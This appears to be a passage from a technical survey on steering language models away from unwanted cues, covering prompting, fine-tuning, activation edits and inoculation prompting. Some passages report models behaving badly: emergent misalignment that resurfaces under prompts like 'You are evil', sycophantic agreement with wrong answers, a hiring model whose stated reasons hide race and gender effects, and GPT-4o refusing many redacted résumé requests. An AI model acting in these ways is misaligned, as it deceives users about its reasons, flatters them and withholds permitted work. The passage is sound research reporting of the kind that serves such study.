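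Developers rarely want a model to switch from sentiment to punctuation. The base model's use of word overlap on inference pairs is closer to the usual problem. It followed overlap on 69.5% of the test pairs. An instruction to judge whether the premise implies the hypothesis reduced this to 62.1%, while counterexamples reduced it to 45.1%. The 45.1% figure is close to chance, so the model may have stopped using overlap without learning to judge entailment. Text-davinci-002 initially followed overlap on only 39.2% of pairs. The two methods had nearly equal effects on it, with the instruction reducing this to 29.1% and counterexamples to 26.9%.

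These instructions named the feature the model should use, but none named what it should ignore. This is a milder correction than "you are rating reviews with exclamation marks too high".

### Why examples in a prompt can be weak

Counterexamples in a prompt don't change the model's weights, so results from training don't carry over directly. *Mind the instructions* (Weber, Bruni and Hupkes, 2023) compared fine-tuned RoBERTa models with prompted LLaMA models, adapting each with either ordinary data or data that lacked the usual unwanted cues. The choice of data greatly affected the fine-tuned models but hardly affected the prompted ones. A few examples in a prompt therefore have little effect on a model's reliance on a cue, whether they are skewed towards the cue or meant to correct for it.

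The wording of the instruction attached to the test question affected the prompted models' behaviour far more than any other factor, and its effect also depended the most on the rest of the prompt. So a wording's success in one prompt is weak evidence that it will work in another.

Examples in the prompt can still matter when the pattern is extreme. In *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, Schoch and Ji (2025) built prompts from the longest texts in one class and the shortest in the other. Models began to pick up the length cue with about eight such examples. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 200 examples with a length cue, and found that 16 prompt examples with the opposite pattern countered the bias. A preference learned from 200 examples may be easier to shift than one learned from all of the model's training.

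### The same comparison on models from 2026

*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on recent models that read both images and text. In each image, each cue pointed to a different object. Some images showed one object with another's name written across it, and others showed one picture partly covering another. The model had to choose one of 16 names.

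An automated search looked for the prompts that best directed Qwen3.5-9B to each cue, and the final test used objects not used in the search. When not told which cue to use, the model chose the written name 12% of the time. With the best prompts, it chose the written name 98.5% of the time when told to read the text, and the pictured object 96.5% of the time when told to identify the object. Prompts also worked almost perfectly for left, right, top and bottom.

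Prompts worked less well for pictures that overlapped. Across the four models in the main comparison, prompts for the foreground picture succeeded 55% to 76% of the time, and prompts for the background picture 54% to 68%. In another test, the image combined the phase of one picture's spatial frequencies, which carries most of its recognisable structure, with the amplitude of another's. Asking for the amplitude object raised the share of correct choices only from 0.3% to 2.2%, while the share of answers that named neither object rose from 4.1% to 28.6%.

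The researchers also tried putting five solved examples in the prompt, but this almost never worked. When the examples followed the top picture, Gemma-4-E4B chose the top picture 4.6% of the time, down from 48.9% without examples. When they followed the bottom picture, it chose the bottom picture 95.4% of the time. The examples pushed the model towards the bottom picture whichever rule they illustrated.

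When Gavrikov and colleagues asked the models to explain the pattern in the examples, the models named the rule about written text in 74% to 100% of explanations, but followed it in only 3% to 35% of their choices. For the overlapping pictures, they almost never found the rule.

Some instructions may fail because the image-reading part of the model hasn't passed on the information they refer to. The researchers trained simple linear classifiers on the models' internal activity to test which cues could be easily read from it. The classifiers recovered left, right, top, bottom and object cues with 96% to 99% accuracy, but reached at most 86% for foreground and background and 49% for colour channels. Larger Qwen models were easier to direct, though some cues stayed difficult.

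Training on examples worked better than either kind of prompt. The researchers kept the weights fixed and trained 32 extra input vectors on images with conflicting cues. For overlapping pictures, this raised success to between 97% and 99% on the two models tested, compared with at most 68% for prompts. However, training could use up to 320,000 examples (10,000 batches of 32 images), while a prompt with examples contained five.

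### Language patches and the problem of scope

An instruction also has to leave other behaviour unchanged. A model told that "bomb" is praise when it describes food should not read a bomb threat as praise. Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, treated avoiding such side effects as a separate problem from following the instruction.

Each patch has a condition c and a consequence q, as in "If food is described as bomb, then food is good". Given an input x, one part of the model, the gate g, estimates the probability that the condition holds. Another part, the interpreter I, predicts the label using the consequence as a hint. The system then mixes this prediction with the original model's output f:

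new output = g(x, c) · I(x, q) + (1 − g(x, c)) · f(x).

Suppose the original model gives "The tacos were the bomb" a 30% chance of being positive. If the gate outputs 0.9 and the interpreter 0.95, the new probability is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 88.5%. For a review that mentions an actual bomb, the gate might output 0.05, leaving the original prediction almost unchanged. If there are several patches, the system uses only the one with the highest gate value.

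If the training reviews call food "yummy" or "greasy", a model being trained to use patches can learn the usual meanings of those words and ignore the patch. Murty and colleagues therefore replaced such words with invented ones, like "wug", whose meanings changed from example to example. "The food was wug" could be praise under one patch and criticism under another, so the model could tell which only by using the patch.

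A model could also take the reverse shortcut of reading only the patch and answering "positive" whenever it contains "good". To prevent this, the researchers made sure that the patch's consequence did not predict the label unless the model also read the review. This step and the use of invented words both apply the logic of counterexamples, here to make the model rely on words. Without the invented words, accuracy on tests that required the patch fell from 70.6% to 55.6%.

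The researchers compared their system with simply putting the patch in front of the review. Both used T5-large, a language model trained on the task but with no general training in following such instructions.

| Test | No patch | Patch in the prompt | Trained patch system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows an abstract patch where it applies | 50.0% | 68.7% | 100% |
| Keeps its answer where that patch doesn't apply | – | 63.8% | 100% |
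| Follows a patch on food or service when the two differ | 52.1% | 55.7% | 79.6% |
| Accuracy on Yelp reviews with slang | 89.1% | 85.2% | 93.2% |
| Accuracy when the same words have their ordinary meaning | 100% | 70.1% | 100% |

Plain prompting failed the scope tests badly, changing more than a third of the answers that should have stayed the same. On the slang reviews, it did more harm than good. Murty and colleagues saw similar problems in less formal tests of the largest models then available, including GPT-3. Current models follow instructions much better, so these numbers are mainly of historical interest, but the reason for testing near misses still holds.

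The gate was unreliable on a harder task, deciding whether a text describes two people as married. Six of the seven patches, when used alone, lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, because the gate applied them too widely. Using all seven together raised the score from 65.5 to 72.9. The gate's values were often too high, but the most suitable patch usually got the highest value.

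Murty and colleagues also counted how many labelled examples ordinary fine-tuning needed to match the patches. It needed more than 100 on both the marriage task and the Yelp reviews that mention stars, although the patches had raised accuracy on those reviews by only 1.4 points. On the slang reviews, 16 were enough. But as fine-tuning continued, accuracy fell on the control sentences, where the same words have their ordinary meaning, and the results varied greatly between runs.

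This comparison is slightly biased in favour of the patches. The developer had to look at 10 to 20 mistakes before writing the patches, and the system needed separate training on templates written in advance. The slang reviews used for fine-tuning also gave the model little reason to treat literal uses differently, so a set that included literal uses of "bomb" would have been a fairer test of counterexample training.

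### Telling a model not to discriminate

Developers often instruct models not to consider race, gender or age when making decisions. These decisions may have no agreed right answer, so researchers test whether a model relies on a cue by changing only that cue and comparing the results.

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested Anthropic's Claude 2.0 on 70 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or make a job offer. A language model wrote the questions, and each was asked about people with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial or ethnic groups, which gave 9,450 prompts.

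The discrimination score is the difference between the log-odds of "yes" for a given person and for a 60-year-old white man. A score of 1 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%. Without an added instruction, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and was less favourable to older people. The effects for race and for non-binary people were smaller when the model had to infer race and gender from a name.

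Several instructions removed most of the effect. One warned that discrimination was illegal. Another said that a technical quirk had put the person's full profile in the prompt, and asked the model to decide as if it had seen a version without protected characteristics. Both lowered the average score to about 0.15, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 54%.

A model that said yes to everyone would also score zero, so Tamkin and colleagues checked how closely the new decisions followed the old ones. These two instructions nearly removed the cue's influence while leaving most decisions similar, with a correlation of about 92% between the old and new decisions.

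The prompts described each person in a single paragraph. The researchers warned that longer documents, such as résumés, could change the result.

### When the hiring task becomes realistic

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested such instructions on more than 100 real résumés from IT workers. They varied the name and pronouns on each résumé to signal race and gender, and asked models whether to interview the candidate.

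Every prompt contained one of four instructions. The first was a short reminder that discrimination is illegal. The second, taken from Tamkin and colleagues, warned against discrimination for or against historically disadvantaged groups. The third asked the model to check for hidden assumptions, and the fourth set out principles of fair hiring at length.

In the simple setting, these instructions left almost no racial gap. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as Meta's name, office locations and a description of its culture from its careers page. The table shows how many percentage points more often the models chose to interview candidates with Black-associated names.

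| Model | Simple prompt, average | With Meta details, average | With Meta details, lowest and highest instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 8.9 | 7.1 to 11.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 5.4 to 11.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 1.3 to 9.6 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | 4.1 to 14.9 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 7.2 to 12.6 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.4 to 3.5 |

No instruction was best for every model. For GPT-4o, the legal reminder left the smallest racial gap, but for Claude Sonnet 4 it left the largest. The gender gaps favoured women and were generally smaller.

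The models also became more selective when the prompt included company details, which makes differences easier to see because a model that accepts nearly everyone has little room to favour one group. But greater selectivity doesn't explain the result for Claude Sonnet 4. With the legal reminder, it selected about 79% of both groups for interview in the simple setting, compared with 64% of Black and 53% of white candidates in the Meta setting. On the log-odds scale that Tamkin and colleagues used, the gap between the groups grew from about 0.03 to 0.47.

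Karvonen and Marks thought Meta's statements about diversity might be encouraging the bias, but when they removed the statements, the gap stayed about the same size. It also appeared with material from General Motors and Palantir.

Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer seemed to solve the problem at first. The average racial gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 2.4 points with Meta's details in the prompt, but rose to 7.8 points when the researchers added that only about the top 10% of candidates should get an interview.

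In one test with Claude Sonnet 4, the decision on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's apparent identity, but the model's reasoning never mentioned race or gender and always gave other reasons. It recommended an interview for "Tamika Williams", calling her government experience transferable. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, citing an outdated format and a lack of experience at modern technology companies.

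These results show that passing a simple test was poor evidence of how the same instruction would work in a longer prompt. The instructions may still have reduced the bias, but every comparison included one, so the results don't show how large the bias would have been without them.

### Comparing the instruction with no instruction

In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) converted 60 résumés to a standard Japanese format, paired each with 12 male and 12 female names, and asked five models to score the candidates from 1 to 10. Without an instruction, candidates with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average than those with male names.

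The researchers then told the models in Japanese to ignore the candidate's name and gender completely, not to infer gender from the name, and to judge only skills, experience and achievements. This instruction named the cue directly, like instructions that tell AI judges to ignore answer length. Hoffstedde and colleagues found no meaningful reduction overall.

The instruction had mixed effects on individual models. The preference for female names, measured in standard deviations of the difference between paired scores, fell from 0.38 to 0.29 for GPT-4o and from 0.31 to 0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It rose from 0.07 to 0.13 for Llama 3.3 70B. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the instruction may have helped some models slightly, but it didn't make any of them reliably ignore the name.

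Removing the name eliminated nearly all of the effect, but GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests in which a privacy filter had replaced the name with a placeholder.

Deleting names won't always be enough either. Karvonen and Marks removed them and instead listed candidates as members of an alumni network at either a historically Black college or a mostly white university. Mistral Small 24B still favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges by an average of 7.6 points, although a college can signal things other than race. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) reports that language skills helped 18 models infer ethnicity from anonymised résumés, and hobbies helped them infer gender. Asking the models for a rationale didn't reliably reduce the resulting disparities and made some worse.

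A developer can't safely write an instruction that assumes the bias always favours the same group. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, audited 14 models and found that the direction of the bias had reversed between model generations. The direction may also depend on the task. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five models to estimate salaries for matched résumés. All five gave the male versions higher salaries on average, so telling them to stop favouring women would have been the wrong correction. The male versions also described the candidate in more stereotypically male terms, which accounted for part of the gap.

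### Changing the model's internal state

Karvonen and Marks compared the instructions with a direct edit to the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it reads text. They ran the model on matched scenarios from Tamkin and colleagues and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the averages gave a direction associated with race or gender. They scaled it by how much each activation normally varied and set its length to one.

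If v is an activation and u is one of these directions, the product ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along it. The edit moves every activation to b, the midpoint between the two groups:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u.

For example, if the group averages along the direction were 3 and 1, the edit would set every candidate's value to 2. It does this for race and gender at every word and layer, so later parts of the model can no longer use the difference along those directions. The weights don't change, but the developer needs access to the activations, which a company using a closed model through an online service doesn't have.

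The researchers tested the edit on four open-weight models, keeping the anti-bias instructions in the prompt. It reduced the average gap across the four instructions to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually to below one. These averages are small partly because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. With Meta's details in the prompt, Mistral's racial gap ranged from 1.8 points in favour of Black candidates to 3.2 in favour of white ones.

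The edit also worked on a cue that the researchers hadn't used to construct it. They derived the directions from invented scenarios about people, but the edit still changed Mistral's 7.6-point preference for graduates of historically Black colleges into a one-point preference against them. An instruction to ignore names would not have covered colleges.

Performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than half a point for Mistral and Gemma-2 27B, by 1.1 points for Gemma-3 27B and by 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. The edit also raised the share of candidates that Gemma-3 12B recommended for interview in the Meta setting, from 53.5% to 67%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias. For this model, the edit did close the gap between Black and white candidates, but it also made the screening more lenient, raising the rate by about 8 points for Black candidates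 and 18 for white ones.

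## What happens when verbal feedback is built into training?

An instruction in the prompt works only while it is there, and its effect can shrink as the prompt grows. A developer who can train the model can instead build the correction into its weights. To do this, the developer first turns the instruction into training examples.

Suppose the feedback is "you are rating reviews with exclamation marks too high". The developer collects reviews along with the model's ratings, then asks a language model to revise each rating based on the feedback. The developer then trains the first model to prefer the revised ratings to its original ones. The trained model may never see the feedback.

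When verbal feedback is built into training, it reaches the model being trained as examples, along with any misreading of the feedback by the model that revised the ratings. A revision can also change more than the developer asked for. For example, an email rewritten without emojis may end up shorter and more formal, and training then favours all three changes.

### From a sentence to a training signal

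The simplest way to build verbal feedback into training is context distillation. The model answers each question with the feedback in its prompt and is then trained to give the same answer without the feedback. This makes the prompt's effect permanent, including any mistakes it causes.

Another version also uses the original answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs in which one answer, y⁺, is better than the other, y⁻. Here y⁺ is the revised answer and y⁻ is the original. If π₀ is the probability the model gave an answer before training and π is the probability it gives now, the loss for a pair is

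−log σ(β · [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))]),

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the revised answer gains probability relative to the original. A smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point.

Stephan and colleagues worked out the ideal result of training on such pairs. If π⁺ is the distribution of revised answers and π⁻ that of the originals, the final probability of an answer is proportional to

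(π⁺ / π⁻^(1−β))^(1/β).

With β = 1, this is π⁺, so the trained model answers as the revising model did. A smaller β makes the trained model overshoot the revising model's behavior.

Suppose the model originally calls the review "What a night!" positive 80% of the time, but only 50% of the time after reading the feedback. With β = 1, training lowers the rate to 50%. With β = 0.5, the formula gives 20%, although nothing in the review's wording is negative. Training may stop well before this point, but correcting a bias in this way could produce the opposite bias.

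### Teaching a model where feedback applies

People rarely spell out where their feedback stops applying. Someone who asks for no emojis in emails to their boss probably doesn't mind them in emails to friends. Stephan and colleagues collected 100 pieces of feedback that apply only in some contexts, writing half themselves and having GPT-4 write the rest. Their method, C3PO, turns each one into training data in four steps:

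1. GPT-4 lists kinds of request to which the feedback could apply and writes in-scope prompts for each.
2. GPT-4 writes near-scope prompts, which resemble the in-scope ones but don't call for any change.
3. The researchers add unrelated prompts from an existing collection.
4. The model answers all the prompts, then revises only its in-scope answers to follow the feedback.

The training loss combines the three kinds of prompt:

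L = L_DPO(in scope) + λ₁ · L_SFT(out of scope) + λ₂ · L_SFT(near scope).

The DPO term teaches the model to prefer its revised answers. The other two terms, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂, use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to teach it to reproduce its original answers. The near-scope prompts are counterexamples. Without them, a model learning to answer Python coding questions with bare code could learn to do so whenever a prompt mentions Python.

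The researchers trained Mistral-7B-Instruct separately on each piece of feedback, using 960 near-scope and 960 unrelated prompts for each. They then scored its answers to new prompts against the original model's. Adherence runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means the new answers follow the feedback much better. The score for unwanted change measures how much the answers changed, in either direction, on prompts where the feedback doesn't apply, and 0 means no change. Simple rules scored the answers for 14 pieces of feedback, and GPT-4 scored the rest.

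| Method | Adherence in scope | Unwanted change elsewhere | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 | 0.587 |
| Feedback in the prompt, with reasoning first | 0.402 | 0.246 | 0.578 |
| Context distillation | 0.470 | 0.269 | 0.601 |
| Context distillation with out-of-scope examples | 0.367 | 0.133 | 0.617 |
| DPO on in-scope pairs only | 0.326 | 0.517 | 0.405 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 | 0.707 |

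The overall score gives equal weight to adherence to the feedback and to avoiding unwanted changes in other behaviour. Compared with prompting, C3PO reduced unwanted changes by about 70%, but it also reduced adherence by about 17%. Prompting would score higher only if adherence counted roughly three times as much as avoiding unwanted changes.

Prompting did badly where the feedback was irrelevant, even though the prompt told the model to apply it only where relevant. Asking the model to first reason about whether the feedback was relevant halved the unwanted change, but it also made the model follow the feedback less where it did apply.

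DPO on the in-scope pairs alone had the worst overall score. Adding the two SFT terms reduced unwanted change, as intended, but also raised adherence from 0.326 to 0.563. Training only on preferences may have pushed the model too far from its normal answers, as in the overshooting rating example. Adherence fell substantially when the researchers constrained the model too strictly, by making it match the original model's full word probabilities on out-of-scope prompts.

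Each correction was a small set of added weights, and corrections learned separately were easy to combine. In a test of 10 pairs, adding both sets to the model gave almost the same scores as using each alone.

The training and test prompts came from the same categories, so these results are weak evidence about kinds of request that GPT-4 didn't generate. Most of the feedback also concerned the form of an answer, which is easy to see in the text. C3PO passed a scope test, but Stephan and colleagues didn't run a reversed-cue test to see whether a sentence such as "ignore the punctuation" stops a classifier relying on punctuation.

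### Training a model to avoid any named topic

C3PO builds one correction into the weights. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) instead trains models to follow a correction given later, in the prompt, as Murty and colleagues did with language patches. The prompt names a topic to avoid and an alternative to discuss. For example, a chatbot for applicants to British universities might be told not to mention American ones.

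GPT-4 proposed about 2,500 pairs of rival topics, such as Nike and Adidas. Another language model, StableBeluga2, wrote conversations in which the chatbot eventually mentioned the forbidden topic. StableBeluga2 then criticised the chatbot's last message and rewrote it to discuss the alternative. The original and rewritten messages formed a preference pair without a separate ranking step. The dataset had 162,000 conversations.

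StableBeluga2 didn't always remove the forbidden topic when it revised a message. It had first written a plan for each conversation, and it tended to leave the topic in when the plan was still in its prompt. The researchers removed the plan and discarded pairs in which the revised message still mentioned the topic. Checking for a named topic is easy, but it would be much harder to tell whether a revised rating still depended on an exclamation mark.

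Castricato and colleagues trained two sizes of OpenHermes, a chat model, with β = 0.5. They tested the models on topic pairs that didn't appear in training, using conversations designed to lead to the forbidden topic. In some, the user asked about it directly.

| Model | Mentions the topic, no instruction | Mentions the topic when told to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes 7B, trained | 34% | 17% |
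| OpenHermes 13B | 34% | 34% |
| OpenHermes 13B, trained | 34% | 15% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

Before training, the instruction had no useful effect on either size of OpenHermes. After training, it cut mentions of the unwanted topics by about half, bringing the 13B model close to GPT-4. Without the instruction, the trained models mentioned these topics as often as before, so the training hadn't taught them to avoid the topics in general. Scores on standard benchmarks barely changed.

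Training on examples had therefore made the models better at following verbal feedback, including feedback about topics they hadn't trained on. The researchers left open whether this would extend to avoiding a whole category or several topics at once. The test also counts whether a model mentions a topic, which is different from whether the topic influences its answer. A hiring model can use a candidate's gender without mentioning it, as Claude Sonnet 4 did with race and gender in Karvonen and Marks's experiment.

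### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

C3PO and Direct Principle Feedback change the training answers to follow the verbal feedback. Inoculation prompting keeps flawed answers and changes the instructions to match them, asking the model to use the unwanted cue during training but not afterwards.

Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on the restaurant reviews, where only reviews that mentioned ambiance scored 3 or 4. Each prompt contained a review and a list of the subjects it mentioned, such as "food, service", which made the cue easy to find. They measured accuracy with the cue reversed, giving each score from 0 to 4 equal weight, and averaged the results of at least 10 training runs. For comparison, they trained a model on reviews without the skew.

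All six inoculation prompts tested gave substantially better results than training normally and adding an instruction at test time. Prompts that described the pattern worked better than prompts that told the model what scores to give. Referring to ambiance as one of the listed categories also worked better than mentioning "reviews about ambiance". Spelling out the exact scores made the results slightly worse.

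Prompts that attributed the higher scores to food or shoe size worked much less well, which suggests that the sentence had to describe the actual cue. The comparison matters because any difference between the training and test prompts might weaken what the model carries over.

The method also worked when food was the cue and the prompts didn't list the subjects. Using an inoculation prompt on data without the cue didn't significantly harm accuracy. This is useful for developers who suspect a cue but aren't sure it is there, though they still have to think of the cue first.

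### Why this can work

A model usually changes less in training when it already does what the examples show. If the model is told in the prompt that reviews mentioning ambiance get higher scores, it can predict many of those scores without changing how it treats ambiance in general. It still has to learn whatever it can't predict from the prompt.

Wichers and colleagues put this into a rough formula. Let T₀ be how much the original model relies on the cue with an ordinary prompt, T_s how much it does so with the inoculation prompt, and T* how much the training data reward. After training with the inoculation prompt, reliance under an ordinary prompt is

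T₀ + k · (T* − T_s),

where k is the share of the change that carries over from one prompt to the other.

Suppose reliance runs from 0 to 100, with T₀ = 10, T* = 100 and k = 1. Training with an ordinary prompt raises reliance from 10 to 100. If the inoculation prompt elicits a reliance of 60 before training, training adds 40, so reliance under an ordinary prompt ends up at 50. If the inoculation prompt elicits 100, training adds nothing, and reliance under an ordinary prompt stays at 10.

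If the inoculation prompt also elicits the behaviour the developer wants, the model doesn't learn that behaviour either. In one of the researchers' experiments, the training answers were both playful and empathetic. Asking for playful answers during training stopped the model from becoming more playful by default, but also from becoming more empathetic, probably because playful answers tend to be warm.

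Developers can therefore choose a prompt before training by checking how strongly each candidate makes the original model use the cue. In the ambiance experiment, the researchers measured this as accuracy with the cue intact minus accuracy with it reversed. This difference had a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy after training. The calculation included neutral and unrelated prompts, so part of the correlation may reflect the difference between prompts that mention ambiance and prompts that don't.

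The correlation was weaker in three other settings, at 0.57, 0.57 and 0.69. In one of these, Gemma 2B was trained on maths conversations in which the user's proposed answer was always right and the assistant always praised and confirmed it. Gemma learned to agree with wrong answers too. Inoculation prompts that elicited no extra agreement before training never helped, but three that elicited a lot didn't work well either. The check is therefore better at ruling out bad prompts than at finding the best one.

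Small changes in wording had large effects. Training with the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced the model's later agreement with wrong answers, while "Respond as if the above solution is correct" was much less effective. Prompts that asked for praise made the model praise users less after training, but it still agreed with their mistakes, so measuring praise alone would have missed the remaining sycophancy.

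Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), who independently developed the method under the same name, offer a similar explanation. A prompt that makes the training data less surprising reduces the pressure to change the model's behaviour everywhere.

They tested this by first teaching Qwen2.5-7B to answer in German when its prompt said "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it said "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers. When this second stage used a generic prompt, the model began answering in German as Bob too, but when it used "You are Alice", the model still answered in Spanish as Bob. The "You are Alice" prompt didn't keep German from spreading to Bob in a model that had skipped the first stage, so it worked only when the model already associated Alice with German. The effect was weaker in a similar test that used capital letters instead of German.

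### The behaviour is still there

An inoculated model can still learn to produce the unwanted behaviour under certain prompts. When Wichers and colleagues asked their inoculated model to use the ambiance cue at test time, it relied on the cue more than a model trained without inoculation did.

Other prompts can bring the behaviour back by accident. Tan and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. They inoculated with a prompt calling the model malicious and evil. The trained model seldom misbehaved under ordinary prompts, but it did when told "You are evil", and sometimes even when told "You write secure code".

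O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to avoid such accidents by tying the behaviour to an invented token with no ordinary meaning. But two words they found by asking their models for synonyms of the token also raised the misalignment rate. On out-of-distribution questions, the rate was 0.17 with the default prompt, 0.37 with a prompt containing "quarantine" and 0.33 with one containing "simulation".

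In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), Riché and colleagues found that one model wrote more poetically under certain prompts even before training. A higher rate of a behavior under some prompt therefore isn't always a side effect of inoculation, so they propose correcting for the original model's response to the same prompt.

Developers have adopted inoculation prompting despite this weakness. In *Conditional Misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) cite a report that the technique reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's production reinforcement learning, and that the company has begun using it to train Claude. They warn that standard tests can miss the remaining misalignment because they may not include prompts resembling the training data. Their own experiments suggest that including written reasoning in the training data is a partial remedy, as it reduced DeepSeek-V3.1's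 rate of misaligned answers under the exact training prompt from 18.4% to 3.1%.

### Combining the words with counterexamples

If every training example carries the inoculation prompt, none shows the right behaviour under an ordinary prompt. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, therefore include a few clean examples, which show the wanted behaviour without the unwanted one. Clean examples are 5% of the data in their main experiments. The researchers repeat them until they make up 25% of the training run and pair them with varied prompts that don't ask for the unwanted behaviour. All the other examples keep the inoculation prompt.

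They tested this on six combinations of model and behaviour. In one, the model learned to introduce itself from answers that also flattered the user. In all six, when the prompt didn't ask for the unwanted behaviour, models trained this way showed it less often than models trained with ordinary inoculation. On average, they also kept more of the wanted behaviour.

The clean examples account for only part of the gain. When the researchers repeated them just as often but added the inoculation prompt to them too, the results improved less. Flawed examples missorted into the clean group brought back much of the unwanted behaviour, while clean examples missorted into the inoculated group did little harm. It is therefore safer to leave uncertain examples in the inoculated group.

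In the invented restaurant reviews, the exclamation mark points to the wrong label in 50 exceptions, which make up 5% of the data. If a developer applied this method and gave ordinary prompts only to those 50, the model could learn that an exclamation mark under such a prompt means a negative review. The developer would have to add 50 reviews with ordinary prompts in which the mark and the label agree, so that the mark doesn't predict the label under those prompts.

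Anyone could still get the unwanted behaviour by asking for it. Replacing up to half of the flawed answers under the inoculation prompt with clean ones reduced the behaviour roughly in proportion, but didn't remove it.

### Keeping the feedback in the training data

C3PO's preference pairs don't include the reason one answer is better. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (September 2026), ranks training methods by how much of the feedback they preserve. Some keep the whole critique as text. Others use it only to decide which answers to train on, or reduce it to scores for individual steps. Preference training keeps the least, only the fact that one answer was preferred to another.

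Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, keep all of it. They collect answers from a model, get written feedback on each, and train the model to produce the answer when given the question and the feedback. The ideal result is a model that gives answer o to question x with probability proportional to

π_ref(o | x) · p(c | x, o),

where π_ref is the original model and p is the chance that the answer would receive feedback c. When using the trained model, the developer puts favourable feedback in the prompt, and the model produces the kind of answer that tends to earn it. A further stage has the model write answers this way, collects new feedback on them and trains again.

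For example, suppose the original model writes a padded answer 90% of the time and a concise one 10% of the time. If the reviewer praises 10% of padded answers and 90% of concise ones, then asking for a praised answer produces each kind half the time. A reviewer who liked padding would make padded answers more common, so this method still passes on the reviewer's unwanted cues.

In the main experiments, GPT-5-nano wrote the feedback used to train Qwen2.5-7B. After both stages, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 38.7% on five maths benchmarks, compared with 38.4% for GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that used numerical scores from GPT-5-nano. Training on verbal feedback therefore worked about as well as training on numerical scores.

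The model also learned to produce bad answers on request. On one maths benchmark, it scored 68.5% with favourable feedback in the prompt and 17.1% with harsh criticism. Like an inoculation prompt, the criticism accounts for the flaws in an answer, so the model can learn from flawed answers without repeating their faults under favourable prompts. Luo and colleagues didn't test whether this stops a model relying on unwanted cues.

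Tayal and colleagues warn that models trained to respond to critiques may also learn to follow wrong ones. They also note that no theory yet establishes when verbal feedback makes a model learn faster or behave better.

Feedback about length caused a separate problem for Luo and colleagues. When the favourable comments included praise for being concise, the model wrote shorter answers, the reviewer praised those, and further training made them shorter still. Training also became less stable. After the researchers removed comments about length, the answers grew steadily longer.

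## Does correcting a model's explanations correct its decisions?

Preference pairs and inoculation prompts target a model's answers. Explanation constraints also target its reasons, by constraining either its attributions or its written explanations. Both kinds of constraint assume that the reason the developer corrects is the one that drives the decision.

### A penalty on the cue

Ross and colleagues start from a mask, A. For each training example n and input feature d, the developer sets A_nd to 1 if the feature should be irrelevant and to 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

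L = −Σ_n Σ_k y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i².

- The first term rewards right answers. Here y_nk is 1 if k is the correct class for example n, and ŷ_nk is the probability the model gives that class.
- The second term is for right reasons. It adds up the log-probabilities of all the classes and measures how fast this sum changes when feature x_nd changes slightly. The mask keeps only the features that should be irrelevant.
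- The third term is an ordinary penalty on large weights θ, which keeps the model simple.

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the gradients of irrelevant features because nobody knows in advance how large the gradients of the relevant ones should be.

### The penalty in a model with two features

Suppose a small model classifies the invented restaurant reviews, half of which are positive. Let c be +1 if the wording is favourable and −1 if not, and m be +1 if the review has an exclamation mark and −1 if not. The model gives the review a probability p = σ(w_c·c + w_m·m) of being positive.

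With two classes, the inner sum is log p + log(1 − p), and its slope with respect to m is w_m(1 − 2p). Each review therefore adds λ₁·w_m²(1 − 2p)² to the loss.

Without the penalty, the best weights are w_c = log 9, or 2.20, and w_m = log 19, or 2.94. They correspond to the odds of 9 to 1 from the content and 19 to 1 from the mark. With λ₁ = 1, two of the reviews contribute these amounts:

| Review | Probability of positive | Right answers | Right reasons |
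|---|---|---|---|
| "The soup was wonderful!" (positive) | 99.4% | 0.006 | 8.47 |
| "The soup was cold!" (negative) | 67.9% | 1.13 | 1.11 |

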